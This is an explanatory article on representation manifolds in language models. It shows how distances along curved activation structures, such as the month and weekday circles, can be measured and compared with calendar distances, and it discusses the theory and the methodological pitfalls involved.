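# Representation manifolds in language models: measuring distance along them and comparing it with known conceptual structure

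## What is a representation manifold, and why measure distance along it?

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, study what those lists encode. For some concepts, the lists lie near a curve or surface, called a representation manifold. The lists for the twelve months lie near a closed loop, in calendar order, and those for the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve. We can measure how far apart two dates are along such a curve and compare that distance with the number of days between them. If the two agree for every pair, the model's representation reproduces the calendar's distances as well as its order. A mismatch may show where the model's version of a concept differs from the human one.

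### Activations, and two ways to compare them

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using the surrounding text. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Mistral 7B, an open model, an activation has 4,096 numbers. The term also covers the single vector that an embedding model produces for a whole text, which has 3,072 numbers in one OpenAI model.

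An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The straight-line distance between two activations, also called Euclidean distance, is the square root of the summed squared differences between their numbers. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For arrows of length one, each measure determines the other, because the squared straight-line distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

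### Concepts as directions, and then as positions

Most work on what activations encode starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It says that each concept has its own fixed direction in activation space, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present in the text. The sum is sparse, meaning that only a few of the many possible concepts appear in any one input. Typical examples of concepts are floppy ears, the Eiffel Tower and Arabic text, each of which is either absent or present to some degree.

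A model can represent many more concepts than its space has dimensions. A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more at nearly right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the account of how networks use these extra directions, and named it superposition. Superposition causes interference, since reading off one concept also picks up a little of every other concept whose direction is slightly tilted towards it. The interference stays small when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

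A direction with a strength works well for representing the Eiffel Tower, but less well for a date, which has a value as well as a presence. In 2024 this led researchers to separate two ideas that the linear representation hypothesis had combined. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the important part of "linear" is that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The idea that each concept occupies a single dimension is separate, and one can drop it while keeping the rest of the hypothesis.

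Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the resulting multidimensional hypothesis as

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) · v_f(x), summed over the features f present in x.

x is an input, Ψ(x) is its activation, and a feature is a concept that can take values. The number ρ_f(x) is the feature's strength, which is always positive when the feature is present. The vector v_f(x) has length one and lies in a subspace of only a few dimensions set aside for that feature, where its direction encodes the feature's value. In a sentence about a train on Tuesday, for example, the weekday feature contributes one term, whose length reflects how strongly the weekday figures in the text and whose direction distinguishes Tuesday from Wednesday. If v_f never changes with the input, the formula reduces to the original hypothesis. The feature's representation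 manifold is the set of all directions that v_f takes as the value varies.

### A concept as a set of values with distances

Comparing the model's distances with a concept's structure also requires distances between the concept's values. Modell and colleagues therefore define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. This distance must be symmetric, zero only between a value and itself, and never longer than a detour through a third value.

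The years of the twentieth century form an interval, where the distance between years x and y is |x − y|, so 1914 and 1939 are 25 years apart. Dates within a year form a circle. If we number them from 0 to 364, the distance between dates x and y is min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|) days, so 31 December is one day from 1 January instead of 364. Species form a tree, where the distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them through their most recent common ancestor.

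A researcher always has to propose the metric. The calendar provides an obvious one for dates, but Modell and colleagues concede that it is hard to name even a reasonable starting guess for emotions. A poor match may therefore mean either that the model doesn't encode the concept's distances or that the researcher chose the wrong metric.

### Straight across or along the curve

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat when you zoom in far enough on any point. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because every small piece of it looks like a piece of a line, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold.

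If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, January and July are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the arc. Neighbouring months are about 0.518 apart in a straight line and 0.524 along the arc, so the two measures nearly agree. Along the arc, January is six times as far from July as from February, which matches the calendar. In a straight line, it is only about 3.9 times as far, because the line to July cuts through the middle of the circle, where there are no months. Straight-line distance is therefore close to distance along the curve for nearby points but increasingly too short for distant ones, and the error grows sooner on curves that bend more.

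Modell and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to measure distance along the manifold. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the length of a path on the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The model represents months as a circle" can mean several things, and the evidence needed differs for each.

The weakest claim is about topology, the properties of a shape that stay the same when it is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing. The claim holds if the activations for dates form a closed loop, those for years form an unbroken curve with two ends, and those for species form a branching shape. It would still hold if the months were in scrambled order around the loop.

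The next claim is that the values appear along the shape in the same order as in the concept. This claim doesn't specify how they are spaced. For example, winter could take up a tenth of the loop and summer the rest.

The strongest claim is isometry up to scale, meaning that all distances along the manifold equal the external reference distances the researcher chose, after multiplication by one constant. The constant only converts units, since a day, for example, has no natural equivalent length in activation space.

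For a concept whose values form a continuum, the first two claims follow from one assumption, which Modell and colleagues call the continuous correspondence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, values and directions match one to one, and a small change in value makes only a small change in direction. For the closed and bounded sets of values they consider, the match is then a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous both ways and so preserves loops, ends and branches. A homeomorphism need not preserve distances. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, they found the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order along a curve, with the gaps between recent years stretched.

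The hypothesis implies very little when a concept has only a few separate values, because any seven points are topologically the same as any other seven, whether they are arranged in a ring or clumped together. Saying that the days of the week form a circle therefore means that each day lies closest to the days before and after it, which is a claim about distance.

### How the circles came to light

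Researchers suggested that a feature might occupy a manifold before such features were found in large language models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah and Josh Batson discussed the orientation of a curve in an image, whose possible values form a circle, and studied how a toy network would store it.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They started from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Covering a circle takes several dictionary directions, which lie close together in angle. So the researchers grouped directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the resulting clouds of points. To exclude clouds that only look two-dimensional,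 they defined a feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test because they are independent, and dog breeds would fail because they exclude one another.

Days of the week, months and years of the century appeared as rings in the right order in GPT-2, as did days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on the irreducibility scores, though the researchers had first picked them out by eye. The researchers say they do not know why they found so few other interpretable cases.

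They then asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. When the researchers overwrote the circular part of an early activation with the position of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the rings but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as random guessing would, so a clean shape does not guarantee that a model can use it.

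A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 in ordinary base ten and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating around the circle on which its months lie. The earlier result can still hold, because overwriting a position on the circle changes which month enters the sum, however the model adds.

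### A bend in the third dimension

Engels and colleagues published two-dimensional pictures of these rings, which they made using principal component analysis. This method finds the perpendicular axes along which a cloud of points spreads most. The first axis mostly captured the feature's intensity, so they plotted the second and third. They remark that the whole object is best thought of as a cone.

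Modell and colleagues returned to the weekdays and months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They scaled every vector to length one, which removes intensity, and plotted three axes instead of two. The points still formed the familiar ring when seen from above, but the ring also rose and fell along the third axis.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for bends of this kind. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry forces the months' coordinates to be sine and cosine waves around the year in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such co-occurrence. The pair with one cycle a year forms the circle. Waves with two or more cycles add the bends, but their amplitudes are smaller, so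 a plot of the two widest axes leaves them out. The predicted shapes also closely match activations from large language models, although the proof does not cover those models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) call the saddle-shaped members of this family "Pringle" manifolds, after the crisps, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*.

The bend affects distances measured along the manifold. If the rim of a circle of radius 1 rises and falls twice per turn, by half the radius each way, opposite points are still exactly 2 apart in a straight line, but the path between them along the rim grows from 3.14 to about 3.82. Olah warned in 2024 that even if a manifold projects cleanly onto its first few axes, the remainder may be what makes the distances right, though it is tempting to dismiss it as noise.

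### How far the word "manifold" is justified

Nobody has shown that activations for a concept form a manifold in the strict mathematical sense. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and they adopt the strict definition as a working assumption. Other work uses the word even more loosely. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) points to recent work that applies it to nearest-neighbour statistics without recovering geodesics, curvature or topology.

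Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, strictly tested whether the vectors that four open models assign to tokens before the first layer form a manifold. Around a given token, they counted how many others fall within a growing radius. On a gently curved manifold, this count rises as a fixed power of the radius, and that power is the manifold's dimension. In all four models, they found many tokens where the power changes abruptly, so the vocabulary as a whole cannot be a manifold with low curvature and the same dimension everywhere. The test covered tens of thousands of unrelated tokens at the input, so it leaves open whether the values of a single concept form a manifold deeper in the network.

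Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the weekday ring represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as much as clock times did. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them after the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words give to all seven days alike.

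Researchers draw the arc from Monday to Tuesday themselves, so its length depends on how they draw it. Gupta and colleagues note that this is most likely for weekdays, which are separate values to begin with, and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour. The 365 dates of a year sit much closer together on their loop, so a path from each date to the next crosses far less empty space.

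## Why should distance along the manifold match distance between concepts?

The continuous correspondence hypothesis implies that the years lie in order along a curve, but it doesn't determine how far apart they are. Modell and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis, about cosine similarity. Together, the two imply that distance along the manifold is proportional to distance between concept values. The proof is short, and nearly all the assumptions that could fail in practice are in the second hypothesis.

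### The two hypotheses

The map φ takes a concept value z to its direction φ(z), a unit vector. Hypothesis 1, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, requires φ to be continuous and one-to-one.

Hypothesis 2 ties cosine similarity to the concept's own distance d. It requires a function g and a cut-off ε such that

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²) whenever d(z, z′) ≤ ε.

The function g must have a continuous second derivative and slope downwards at zero, written g′(0) < 0. Because g depends only on distance, 3 March and 5 March must be exactly as similar as 20 August and 22 August. Pairs further apart than ε, such as January and July, may have any similarity. A researcher doesn't need to know g or ε to use the result.

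### From similarity to length

Since both vectors have length one, the squared straight-line distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Under Hypothesis 2, for nearby values, this becomes

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²).

Every vector has cosine similarity 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1. Very close to zero, a smooth function is almost a straight line, which gives g(d²) ≈ 1 + g′(0)d². The ones cancel, leaving

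‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

The slope g′(0) is negative, so the number under the root is positive. A tiny step on the manifold is therefore a fixed constant times the matching step in the concept.

Now take a path of length L through the concept, such as the one from 1 January to 1 July through every moment between, and cut it into n equal steps. Cut the matching path on the manifold at the same places. In each step the approximation is off by at most a multiple of (L/n)², so over all n steps the errors add up to at most a multiple of L²/n, which vanishes as n grows. The length of a curve is by definition the limit of such sums of short straight steps. This gives Theorem 1:

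length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The map from values to directions scales the length of every path by the same constant, so the shortest path between two values becomes the shortest path between their directions. For dates and years, the reference distance between two values is the length of the shortest path between them. Geodesic distance is therefore proportional to reference distance for every pair, which is isometry up to scale.

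The square inside g is needed for the curve to have finite length. If cosine similarity fell in proportion to d instead of d², a step of size d would have a length proportional to √d. Cutting every step into four would then double the total length, so the total would grow without limit as the steps got smaller.

Theorem 1 also requires continuous paths between a concept's values. There is no such path from Monday to Tuesday if the concept has only seven values, or between living species unless we also count every ancestor along the branches as a value. For such concepts, it is reasonable to test whether the two distances match, but the theorem does not predict that they will.

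### A curve on which straight lines mislead

Here is a curve that meets both hypotheses. Let t be an angle that stands for the time of year, and let

φ(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√2.

The first two coordinates complete one cycle a year, and the last two complete three. Dividing by √2 gives every vector length one. Two values separated by an angle δ have cosine similarity (cos δ + cos 3δ)/2, which depends only on δ, so the same g applies along the whole curve. Near zero, the similarity is approximately 1 − (5/2)δ², with δ in radians. Hence g′(0) = −5/2, and the constant in the theorem is √5, or about 2.24.

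| Separation | Straight-line distance | Distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| 60° | 1.58 | 2.34 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 3.51 |
| 120° | 1.22 | 4.68 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 7.02 |

Distance along the curve grows in exact proportion to angular separation. Straight-line distance rises until the separation reaches about 66 degrees, falls until about 114, and then rises again. If the twelve months were spaced evenly around the year, January would be closer in a straight line to May than to March.

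Adding up short straight steps closely approximates the distance along the manifold. For two values 60 degrees apart, the true length is 2.34. A single straight step measures 1.58, two steps of 30 degrees add up to 2.13, and six steps of 10 degrees add up to 2.32.

### Why would a model bend the curve?

A plain circle would also meet both hypotheses, and its straight-line distances would at least rank the pairs correctly, so the extra dimensions need an explanation.

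Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend their curves to make more functions of a feature's value available to the next layer. Networks pass information between layers largely through weighted sums of the numbers in an activation. If a feature's values lie on a simple arc, a weighted sum can return little besides the value itself. The researchers construct a curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions, from which weighted sums can produce every polynomial in z up to order p. Weighted sums of the worked curve's coordinates likewise include waves with three cycles a year, which no weighted sum on a plain circle can produce. Modell and colleagues offer this explanation as a working hypothesis and do not test it.

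Bending also makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart. On a plain circle of radius 1, values 30 degrees apart have a straight-line distance of 0.52 and a cosine similarity of 0.87. On the worked curve, the distance is 1.06 and the cosine similarity is 0.43, although the vectors are not longer. But some distant values become more alike. At 120 degrees, cosine similarity is −0.5 on the circle and 0.25 on the worked curve.

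The best-studied example in a large model is a count of characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters have appeared since the last break. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each of the 150 possible counts. Six axes captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and on the first three the counts traced a twisting curve much like a helix. Yet a linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a good linear fit does not show that the values lie on a straight line.

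Gurnee and colleagues say the curve twists because the model has to separate 150 counts. If the counts lay along a straight ray, either neighbouring counts would be very close together or the vectors for high counts would be very long. Models also rescale their activations between layers, which removes differences in length. Points on one line then differ in direction by at most 180 degrees, so 150 counts spread evenly over that range would be about 1.2 degrees apart. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbours well apart while all its vectors stay about the same length.

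They illustrated this with two toy models. In the first, they arranged 150 unit vectors in a ring, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest, and compressed them into five dimensions. The compressed ring rippled, and its cosine similarities fell below zero with distance and then rose above it again, as on the worked curve. They found the same pattern, which they call ringing, in Haiku's counts. In the second, each of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all others, and the points settled into a similar curve. The researchers chose which points would be similar in both models, so the models explain the ripples but not why nearby counts should be similar.

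### How much does the theorem assume?

Hypothesis 2 already gives the conclusion for very small distances, since it makes each tiny step on the manifold a constant times the matching step in the concept. Theorem 1 adds up these steps to show that path lengths are proportional to distances in the concept, whatever the curve's shape. This holds even if the curve ripples or doubles back so much that straight-line distances between remote values are meaningless, as in the table above.

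The strong assumption is that the same g applies everywhere, so the manifold stretches the concept equally along its whole length. Hypothesis 1 allows winter to take up a tenth of the loop of dates, but Hypothesis 2 rules this out.

Taken literally, Hypothesis 2 requires the curve to bend equally everywhere as well as stretch equally. This is because a single g must match exactly along the whole curve, and the next term in its expansion depends on how sharply the curve bends. The proof uses only the first term, so a real curve with uneven bends could violate Hypothesis 2 as written and still have the right path lengths.

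We can also make the conclusion trivially true for any unbroken curve with two ends by defining the distance between two values as the length of curve between them. The theorem's prediction can fail only if the researcher fixes the concept's metric beforehand. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found that calendar distance fitted poorly and switched to a logarithmic scale. The good fit that followed is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had chosen that scale in advance.

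Haiku's representation of character counts suggests that unequal stretching may be common. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features that each respond to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. If the model distinguishes 140 from 145 less sharply than 10 from 15, each character probably takes up less length along the curve at high counts. No single g could then relate distance along the curve to the plain difference in counts. The researchers did not measure lengths to test this, but they point out that people and animals perceive numbers in a similar way.

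### An earlier theorem with a weaker assumption

Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2021), two of whom later contributed to Theorem 1, had already worked out what happens when the stretching varies. *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* starts from a table of similarities between pairs of items. It assumes that each item has a hidden position and that, apart from some noise, the similarity between two items is an unknown function f of their positions, called a kernel. The task is to recover the positions from the table alone.

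Their method first uses matrix factorisation to find a vector for each item, so that the inner products of the vectors reproduce the table. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and for vectors of length one it equals cosine similarity. The vectors lie near a manifold that is often strongly curved. Isomap, a method for flattening such shapes, then estimates distances along the manifold and lays the items out to match them.

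For positions on a line, they prove that a short step dz at position z has length √h(z)·dz on the manifold, where h(z) is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y at x = y = z. It measures how quickly similarity changes around z. If f depends only on squared distance, h is the same everywhere, so manifold distance is proportional to true distance. The constant of proportionality is the one in Theorem 1, with f in place of g. For other smooth kernels h can vary, in which case the method recovers the order of the positions but stretches the spacing between them by unknown amounts.

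This result shows that, for concepts on a line, the manifold preserves their order given little more than a smooth kernel under which neighbouring positions are always distinguishable. Preserving their spacing also requires similarity to change with distance in the same way at every position.

Whiteley and colleagues tested the method on places whose true positions are known. One table recorded only whether each pair of about 10,000 airports had at least one flight between them in a given month. Matrix factorisation alone produced a warped map of the United States, and New York and Los Angeles appeared at opposite ends of the country only after Isomap was applied. Another table held correlations between daily temperatures in 2,211 cities, and the positions recovered from it rose steadily with latitude but not with longitude. Whiteley and colleagues also warn that the method is likely to perform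 poorly with few items, because it needs many points close together on the manifold.

### How word statistics could supply g

A language model's training text contains implicit information about how similar the months are to each other. For any two words, we can compare how often they appear near each other with how often they would by chance. Simple word-embedding models approximately factorise the table of these values for all pairs of words, so the inner product of two word vectors is close to the value for that pair.

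Under the symmetry Karkada and colleagues describe, the entry for two months is a function C(Δ) of the time Δ between them. Each month's entry with itself is C(0), so all the month vectors have the same length, and the cosine similarity of two months is C(Δ)/C(0). This is the form Hypothesis 2 requires. The function g comes from the text, and it is the same all year because the symmetry in the text holds for every part of the year.

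In 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, they found that this holds approximately for both months and years, and that C falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The years of the two world wars are exceptions and put kinks in the curve, because so many articles discuss them. "May" is also an exception. Its use as a verb moves its vector away from those of the other months, so they left it out when they computed the axes for their plots.

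The exponential shape is a problem for Theorem 1 because an exponential has a sharp point at Δ = 0. Near that point it falls in proportion to Δ instead of Δ², which makes the length of the curve infinite. The same problem appears in the formula for the waves that make up the month circle. The amplitude of a wave with n cycles a year shrinks roughly as 1/n, but the wave also turns n times as fast, so each extra wave adds nearly the same amount to the squared length of the curve. Keeping four times as many waves therefore roughly doubles the measured length.

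Keeping only a few waves does little harm to a closed loop. Each sine and cosine pair moves around the year at a constant speed, so a curve built from any number of complete pairs stretches the calendar evenly, and only the unit of length changes. A curve with two ends, such as the one for years, has no such pairs, so keeping only a few waves stretches it unevenly, even when the text is perfectly uniform across years. But this unevenness is the same at both ends, so it cannot explain why GPT-2 stretches only the recent years.

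The true kernel may also be rounded at the top. The counts for the months can't show whether it is, because they contain no information about intervals shorter than a month.

Karkada and colleagues trace the symmetry to the many other words whose frequency varies with the season. "Ski" is more frequent around winter and "beach" around summer. If every such word has the same rise and fall over the year, shifted to its own peak, then averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence rate that depends only on the gap between two peaks. To test whether other words are enough to recover the order of the months, they erased the data on how often months occur with one another. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the months and the number words from "one" to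 "seventeen" were not.

This makes the circle robust, but equal stretching is still an assumption, now about the text instead of the model. If word frequencies change more sharply around Christmas than around March, similarity will drop faster in December, and a single g will no longer fit.

The training objective matters too. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. These networks had to encode which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. With 1,000 dimensions available, the vectors for the months formed a circle. This arrangement is useful because related words help to reconstruct each other. For example, "December" in a passage makes "Christmas" more likely.

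The circle disappeared when the network had more dimensions. In a synthetic version with twelve features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions kept the ring, and those with six to ten arranged the features in opposite pairs. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own direction at right angles to the others, which makes all pairs equally far apart, so the distances no longer reflect the ring. The months in the Wikipedia autoencoders also moved towards right angles as the number of dimensions grew, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept an ordered structure up to a higher number of dimensions.

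Extra dimensions help a word-embedding model match the co-occurrence table, which it is trained to reproduce. They have the opposite effect in an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce the presence of each word and relies on co-occurrence when it has few dimensions. A large language model is trained instead to predict the next token, so results from these small models do not settle how closely its g should follow the text.

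Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, adopt the statistical account and expect a model's answers to reflect the same distances. But Prieto and colleagues also produced geometry without any correlations in the data. They trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one city to another among the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. A linear regression on the network's city vectors predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the fit with an R² of 0.98. The network had learned a map because the task required coordinates. A language model could acquire its spacing for a concept from correlations in the data or from the demands of the task, and Prieto and colleagues leave open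 how to tell the two apart in a large model.

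## How is one concept separated from everything else in an activation?

Theorem 1 concerns the direction that encodes one feature's value, but a model only provides the whole activation, which is a sum over every feature in the text. For example, the activation for "1944" in a sentence about a ship also contains terms for ships and for the sentence's grammar and language.

If features lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, their contributions to squared distance add up. Suppose the other features contribute 100 to the squared distance between any two inputs. Two dates that are 1 apart in the date subspace are then √101, or about 10.0, apart in the full activation, and two dates that are 10 apart are √200, or about 14.1, apart, so a tenfold difference shrinks to a 1.4-fold one. Short distances are inflated most, and distance along a curve is measured by adding up short distances.

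Researchers have several ways to isolate one feature, and they usually combine them. Each changes the distances that come out at the end.

### Prompts that vary only the concept

The simplest approach is to write inputs that are identical except for the concept's value. Bhalla and colleagues put 99 ages into sentences such as "They are 34 years old" and 150 temperatures into a similar template, then took the activation at the last token. Modell and colleagues embedded bare dates, from "1st January" to "31st December". Whatever the prompts share adds roughly the same vector to every activation. This vector cancels when we subtract one activation from another, so it doesn't affect straight-line distance. It still affects cosine similarity, which depends on where the origin is.

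Changing the date in a prompt changes more than its position in the calendar. "1st January" and "1st February" share a day number, which could bring their activations closer together than their distance in the calendar would suggest. Years have the same problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found dictionary directions that respond to a year's last digit and therefore activate for every tenth year. Such a direction makes 1914 more similar to 1924 than to 1919.

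Researchers also choose which values of a concept to include. For colours, Modell and colleagues took names from a survey by the webcomic xkcd, then dropped weakly saturated and very bright colours, names that come from fruits or gemstones, and some other outliers. The remaining colours differ mainly in hue, so a circle of hues is a fair reference, but the result applies only to colours of this kind.

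A shape found with one template may also be absent from ordinary text. Engels and colleagues mention earlier work that found a U-shaped curve for the numbers from 0 to 100 but showed it only for one set of prompts.

### Averaging over contexts

Another approach is to collect many inputs with the same value and average their activations. For a species in the DNA model Evo 2, for example, the inputs are stretches sampled from its genome. If the contexts are unrelated to the value, averaging divides their contribution to squared distance by the number of inputs. In the example above, averaging 100 inputs per date reduces that contribution from 100 to 1. The two distances become about 1.4 and 10.0, a sevenfold difference, much closer to the true tenfold one.

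Averaging over many texts doesn't remove context that depends on the value. For example, texts that mention 1944 are often about the war, so the average activation for 1944 includes a component for the war, however many texts are used. A fixed template avoids this problem but has the weaknesses described above.

Averaging over a range of values also flattens bends in the curve. Bhalla and colleagues divided each continuous concept into 5 to 10 bins, averaged each bin, and moved in straight lines between the averages. Other researchers fit a smooth curve, called a spline, through such averages. If we average the worked curve from the theory over six bins of 60 degrees, the wave with one cycle a year keeps 95% of its amplitude, but the wave with three cycles keeps only 64%. The averages therefore lie on a flatter curve, and distances along it are too short. If the original curve bends more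 in some places than in others, the size of this error varies along it.

### Scaling to length one

Two sentences may both mention 1944, but one may relate to the year more strongly than the other. If their year terms have lengths 1 and 3, the terms are 2 apart even though they point the same way. Scaling both to length 1 makes them identical. In the rings that Engels and colleagues found, strength accounted for the most variation, so it would dominate the distances without this scaling.

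The order of isolating a feature and scaling to length one matters. Scaling the whole activation first divides the year term by a length that also depends on all the other features, so differences in the year's strength remain. For the years in GPT-2, Modell and colleagues isolated the feature first and then scaled it. OpenAI's text embeddings already have length one when a researcher receives them, so they are scaled before any concept is isolated.

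Scaling also discards any information the length contains about the value. When a feature's term is short, scaling magnifies its errors, so inputs in which the concept is barely present can land far from the curve.

### Directions that dominate every comparison

In many models, activations for unrelated texts point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured it in 21 language models on sentences in ten languages. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine similarity between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

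Part of what must be separated from a concept is a constant vector that all activations share. Subtracting the mean activation removes it. This vector may have little effect on which activations are neighbours, because Holmström and colleagues found that subtracting the mean changed a score based on each token's five nearest neighbours by only 0.003 on average. But that score only reflects which languages the neighbours belong to, so the neighbours themselves may have changed more.

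Outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates whose values vary far more than the rest, are harder to deal with. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models and found the most extreme case in GPT-2, where one of the 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance of the sentence vectors. The average squared distance between two random vectors is twice the total variance, so this coordinate also accounts for 41% of the average squared distance. Two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

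Scaling the vectors to length one did not solve the problem. Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each model. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the labels in standard datasets of sentence pairs rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information.

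The problem is worse in some models than in others. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the token embeddings of six recent models and reports that those of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model. Before measuring distances for a concept, it makes sense to check how much of the variance across its inputs comes from a single coordinate.

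### Keeping a few principal components

To isolate one concept, we can run principal component analysis on the activations for that concept's inputs and keep only the few axes along which they vary most. If the inputs differ mainly in the concept, these axes should mainly encode it. Dropping the other axes can remove much of the unrelated variation. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of an embedding's 3,072 coordinates. It then adds about 0.61 to the squared distance between two inputs, but only 0.0006 if we keep three axes. The squared distance between vectors of length one is at most 4, so the first amount is substantial and the second is negligible.

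Projecting onto fewer axes can shorten the straight-line distance between two points but never lengthen it. Parts of a curve that are separate in the discarded dimensions can overlap after projection, and bends in those dimensions disappear.

Modell and colleagues found that they usually had to project representations into a low-dimensional space before distances plausibly matched a simple reference such as the calendar. For OpenAI's embeddings, they kept the first few components. They did not subtract the mean first, so positions along the axes are measured from the origin, and the first axis can largely reflect what all the inputs share.

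Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded components are noise, because these components "often show clear structure". Their best explanation is that similarity of meaning is much richer than the simple metrics they compare it with. For instance, 25 December and 1 January are both public holidays in many countries, and a model may represent this as well as how far apart the dates are.

If the embeddings of dates match the calendar only after projection, the match shows that they contain the calendar's structure along with other structure. The distance between the full embeddings of two dates may still not reflect the time between them.

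### How the number of components can favour a hypothesis

In the worked example, distance along the curve is exactly proportional to time if we keep all four coordinates or only the first two, which form a circle. If we keep the first three, the curve stretches some parts of the year about 3.2 times as much as others. A researcher who expects distance to match the calendar would accept two or four coordinates and might dismiss the result with three as a distortion, while one who expects uneven spacing could report three. Whether straight-line distance puts pairs of dates in the right order also depends on whether we keep two coordinates or four.

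With real activations, nobody knows the right number in advance. If a researcher tries several and reports the one whose distances best match the calendar, they have used the calendar to select the data that will test it. The best of ten correlations will usually be higher than a typical one, even if none of the ten projections is special. Choosing which axes to show creates the same problem. Engels and colleagues plotted the components that showed circles most clearly, which is reasonable when searching for candidate shapes but a poor way to test one.

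One remedy is to report the match for every number of components in a range. Another is to choose the number using half of the concept's values and test it on the other half. A third is to fix the number by a rule that doesn't use the reference, such as keeping enough components to explain 98% of the variance.

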